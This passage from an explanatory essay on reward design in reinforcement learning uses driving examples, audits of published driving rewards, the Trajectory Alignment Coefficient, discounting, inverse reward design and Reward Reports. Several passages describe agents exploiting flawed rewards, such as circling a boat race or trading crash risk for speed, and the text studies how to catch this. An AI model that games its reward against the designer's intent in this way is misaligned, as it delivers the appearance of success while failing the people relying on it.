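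Most people find it easier to rank outcomes than to score them. A designer can therefore write down the right ranking first and then test every proposed reward against it. The ranking should include gambles as well as certain outcomes.

The driving example from Knox's lecture shows why, with 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If the chance of a crash is $q$, driving beats staying parked when

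$$10(1-q) - 50q > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when } q < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

A car that crashed on one trip in seven would therefore score better than one that never left the garage. No designer would accept this, although the three reward values look reasonable. It is safer to choose the acceptable crash rate first and calculate the penalty from it. If q is the probability of a crash on each trip, the break-even reward for a crash is $-10(1-q)/q$, so a designer who would tolerate one crash in 100,000 trips needs a value of about −1,000,000.

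Knox warns in his lecture that some learning algorithms clip large rewards, which may change even carefully chosen values. If the algorithm clips rewards to between −1 and 1, a safe trip earns 1 and a crash earns −1, so the car will accept any risk of a crash below one half. A designer may also find that no rewards produce the right order of preference, since Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable reward.

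### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the authors for missing information. The table gives their eight "sanity checks" and the results.

| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
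| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping; none of the 8 studied in detail discussed a guarantee |
| Wrong order | The reward prefers an outcome that people agree is worse | 7 of 9 rewards preferred crashing halfway to staying parked |
| Wrong risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
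| Loopholes | Trained agents show bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one milder case |
| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts the same outcome twice | No count given |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 author teams that described their process |
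| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

It is easy to write a reward function that scores a drive with a crash above a safer alternative. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 point when it crashes, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. The lecture also quotes a published reward from 2019 that gives up to 1 point per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed are enough to offset a crash.

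For the third check, Knox and colleagues converted each reward's break-even risk into kilometres per collision. With values of 10, 0 and −50, the break-even point is one crash for every five safe trips. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, that is one every 5.5 trip lengths, or every 55 km for 10 km trips. For all nine rewards they could test, the break-even crash rate was at least 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

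Some of these results are less damning than they sound. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't matter. The researchers chose the list of attributes that every reward failed to cover, and they call this check highly subjective. Most of the papers also judged their cars by separate metrics, so the results don't mean that anyone wanted a car to drive like this. Still, most of the rewards were badly wrong as statements of what the designers wanted.

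One defence of a small crash penalty is that a large one might teach a car that has just started training never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a car that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. Either way, designers would have to decide on the true value, which they apparently never did in most of these papers.

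### Measuring agreement with a person's ranking

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the comparison of outcomes into a score. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, a computer ranks the same examples by their return, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}}$$

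Here $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X$ counts the pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ counts those tied only in the person's. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the rankings are reversed. Without ties, the score equals the rank correlation Booth and colleagues used to compare rewards.

The table applies it to the driving example, with a second version in which a crash is worth −100.

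| Option, from best to worst | Return if a crash is −50 | Return if a crash is −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 10 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 0 |
| Trip with a 10% chance of a crash | 4 | −1 |
| Certain crash | −50 | −100 |
| **Coefficient** | **0.67** | **1** |

In the first version, the reward gets five of the six pairs right, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The pair it gets wrong is the one that puts a dangerous car on the road, but the coefficient gives every pair equal weight. The second version scores a perfect 1, yet it would still accept a 9% chance of a crash, because the score covers only the trips people ranked and nobody included one with that risk.

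Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on the 11 practitioners who chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Each received a ranking of 12 examples that supposedly came from an expert. With only the rewards and the ranking, they chose correctly 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. They chose correctly 93% of the time when the software also showed each reward's coefficient, and 95% when it added a chart of the rankings. The 41% improvement the researchers report is relative. Participants also found the task much less demanding.

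The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than real reward design. The "expert" ranking came from the true task metric, which also determined which reward was better, so the coefficient nearly gave participants the answer. Real experts make mistakes and take time to rank things. Participants also didn't write any rewards themselves. The study shows that a good summary of someone's preferences helps people choose between rewards, but it doesn't test whether they choose better after the summary is taken away.

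### Discounting and endings

The discount factor and the rules for ending an episode can change the best policy as much as the rewards do, so Bowling and colleagues treat the reward and the discount together as expressing a designer's preferences. Practitioners often see the discount factor as a technical setting, partly because it is hard to tell from a value such as 0.99 how far ahead an agent will look.

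Knox recommends converting it into seconds. If each step lasts $\Delta$ seconds, a reward falls to a tenth of its value after

$$\Delta \times \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma} \text{ seconds}$$

Simulated cars often act ten times a second, which gives these figures.

| Discount factor | Time until a reward counts for 10% | Time until it counts for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
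| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | 3.8 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a crash with a reward of −50 that is 6.6 seconds away counts for only −0.05 now. Knox therefore distinguishes the discount factor that defines the problem from the one an algorithm uses to keep learning stable. For tasks that end, he advises leaving discounting out of the problem definition.

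The point at which an episode ends also affects which policy is best. Another published reward in Knox's lecture gives a car 1 point for getting through an intersection, and takes away 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every step. If the episode stops after 100 steps, a car that never sees a safe gap loses 1 point by waiting. After 1,000 steps, it has lost 10 points, as many as for a collision. If the episode never stops and nothing is discounted, the best policy for a car with no safe gap is eventually to pull out and crash. The mathematics behind these points is certain, but whether designers make better choices after converting their discount factors into seconds is an open question, since Knox reports no test of it.

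### Searching for ways to score well and fail

Before training, a designer can imagine some bad behaviours and calculate their returns. The failures described so far suggest what to try: doing nothing, going round in circles, working slowly to collect more rewards, and ending the episode early to avoid penalties. Calculating the return for doing nothing would have revealed the flaw in participant P25's reward, and calculating it for going round in circles would have revealed the flaw in the boat race reward.

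Knox and colleagues describe a more precise version for agents that have already learned something odd. The designer takes a record of the bad behaviour, makes the smallest change that would fix it, and calculates the return of both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. In the driving papers, they found one racing car that didn't take the best line because its reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track. They suspect that trial and error had already removed the more obvious loopholes and left subtle ones that are hard to notice by watching.

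A search like this depends on the designer's imagination, and some failures involve things the designer has never thought of. *Inverse reward design* gives part of this problem to the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good results in those situations:

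$$P(\tilde{r} \mid r^*) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{true reward } r^* \text{ earned by an agent trained on } \tilde{r}\big]\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{r}$ is the reward the designer wrote, $r^*$ is the one they intended, and $\beta$ is how competent the agent assumes the designer to be. The average is over the environment the designer planned for. The agent then infers from $\tilde{r}$ the range of rewards the designer might have meant.

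"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a designer who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which the reward doesn't mention, so a robot that takes the reward literally has no reason to avoid it. But a penalty of 0, 10 or 100 for touching lava would have led to the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot can't tell from the written reward which penalty the designer would want. If a shortcut across the lava saves 5 points, a cautious robot assumes the penalty is 100, expects a net loss of 95 and goes round.

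In simulations, robots that reasoned this way drove into lava much less often than those that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It worked less well when a classifier had first sorted every square into familiar types of ground, because the robot had to find a reward on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and also work out how uncertain to be about that reward. The designers in these experiments were simulated too, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that real people may make more systematic mistakes. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold, so the researchers hope that future robots will ask the designer instead.

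### Keeping a separate measure for evaluation

If designers use one number both to train an agent and to judge it, they can't discover that the number is wrong. Eight of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping, and none of those eight explicitly separated the shaping hints from the true reward. Only three of them reported the return. When a car in one of the other five crashed often, readers couldn't easily tell whether it had learned badly or had learned exactly what the reward encouraged.

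Knox advises designers to keep the true reward separate from any shaping, which lets them plot both returns during training. If the shaped return keeps rising while the true return falls, the agent is optimizing the shaping rewards at the expense of the task. Booth and colleagues found that many trained people overfit their rewards, which is good evidence that designers need a warning like this.

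The separate measure needs checking as well. California requires companies to report how many miles their self-driving cars cover per *disengagement*, which is counted whenever the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues explain that safety drivers who intervene early lower this figure but also prevent collisions. A careful company could look worse than a careless one on miles per disengagement and better on miles per collision. The two figures are more informative together, though neither reflects how difficult the roads were.

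### Recording the choices

Only one of the ten driving papers fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and length of time step. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors. They suspect, but haven't tested, that papers with missing details also tend to have worse rewards, because the authors hadn't thought of those details as decisions.

Gilbert and colleagues propose a standard document, the *Reward Report*. It would record what kinds of feedback the system uses, which metrics its designers considered, why they thought the rewards and other parts of the problem were appropriate, and what would make them revise the report. Nathan Lambert, one of the four authors, later wrote the textbook on training language models. For the driving example, an entry might read: "A crash is worth −1,000,000 because we accept one crash in 100,000 trips. We tested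 the car only on dry roads in daylight. Review before driving in snow." Inverse reward design also requires the information in the second sentence, because it depends on which situations the designer had in mind.

The proposal's intended readers include regulators, standards bodies and campaign groups, who could use the reports to examine and challenge what a system optimises. The support for it consists of argument and examples from social media, transport and energy, with no measurement of whether writing a report leads anyone to specify a better reward.

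### Whether people can learn these skills

There is much better evidence that these checks find faults than that people can learn to use them. Comparing outcomes comes closest to having been tested as a skill people can learn. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiment, brief instruction changed how people compared clips of an agent, but the more useful, far-sighted method didn't carry over to a new task. In the study by Muslimani and colleagues, people chose better when the software showed them a score, so changing what the software shows may be easier than changing how people think.

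The case for teaching the other skills rests on mathematics, individual examples and the advice of experts, who are often the same few people. Knox, for example, gave the lecture and co-wrote the review of driving papers, the study of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient and the workflow for finding objectives. He writes on one of his slides, "There are no best practices!", but adds that this may change, and he lists validated practices as a project for future research.

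This is a reason to test the skills, but a weak reason to leave them out of courses in the meantime. A simple calculation shows that rewards of 10, 0 and −50 make a one-in-seven chance of a crash worth taking. A controlled trial could show whether students who have done the calculation once will do it again, unprompted, a year later.

### Whose job it is

The first skill, finding out what people want, depends largely on domain experts, and choosing proxies depends partly on them. Designers who rely on their own idea of good driving will probably miss something a cyclist could have told them. A sceptical lecturer might go further and say that all specification skills belong to domain experts, because doctors know which patients need help, road engineers know what makes driving safe, and a machine learning course can't teach either subject.

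But most of the other skills involve translating between what an expert wants and what a formula rewards. A road safety expert can say that one crash in seven trips is unacceptable, but can't be expected to notice that a table of rewards permits it, or that a discount factor of 0.9 gives almost no weight to anything more than a few seconds away. The person who writes the reward is often the only one who can see these problems. Muslimani and colleagues describe reward design in practice as a collaboration in which the practitioner has to find a reward that satisfies the expert's preferences.

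Some people will learn these skills at work, where they have real problems and real clients, but workplace courses tend to be short and many practitioners pick up their methods from colleagues who never learned the skills either. Experienced researchers wrote the driving papers, and experience hadn't taught most of them to compare a crash with a parked car.

Several of these skills would also take little course time to teach. When an assignment already supplies a reward, instructors could ask students what risk of failure that reward makes acceptable, how many seconds ahead the agent looks, and how much reward an agent would earn by doing nothing. Each answer is a number, so an automatic grader could mark it.
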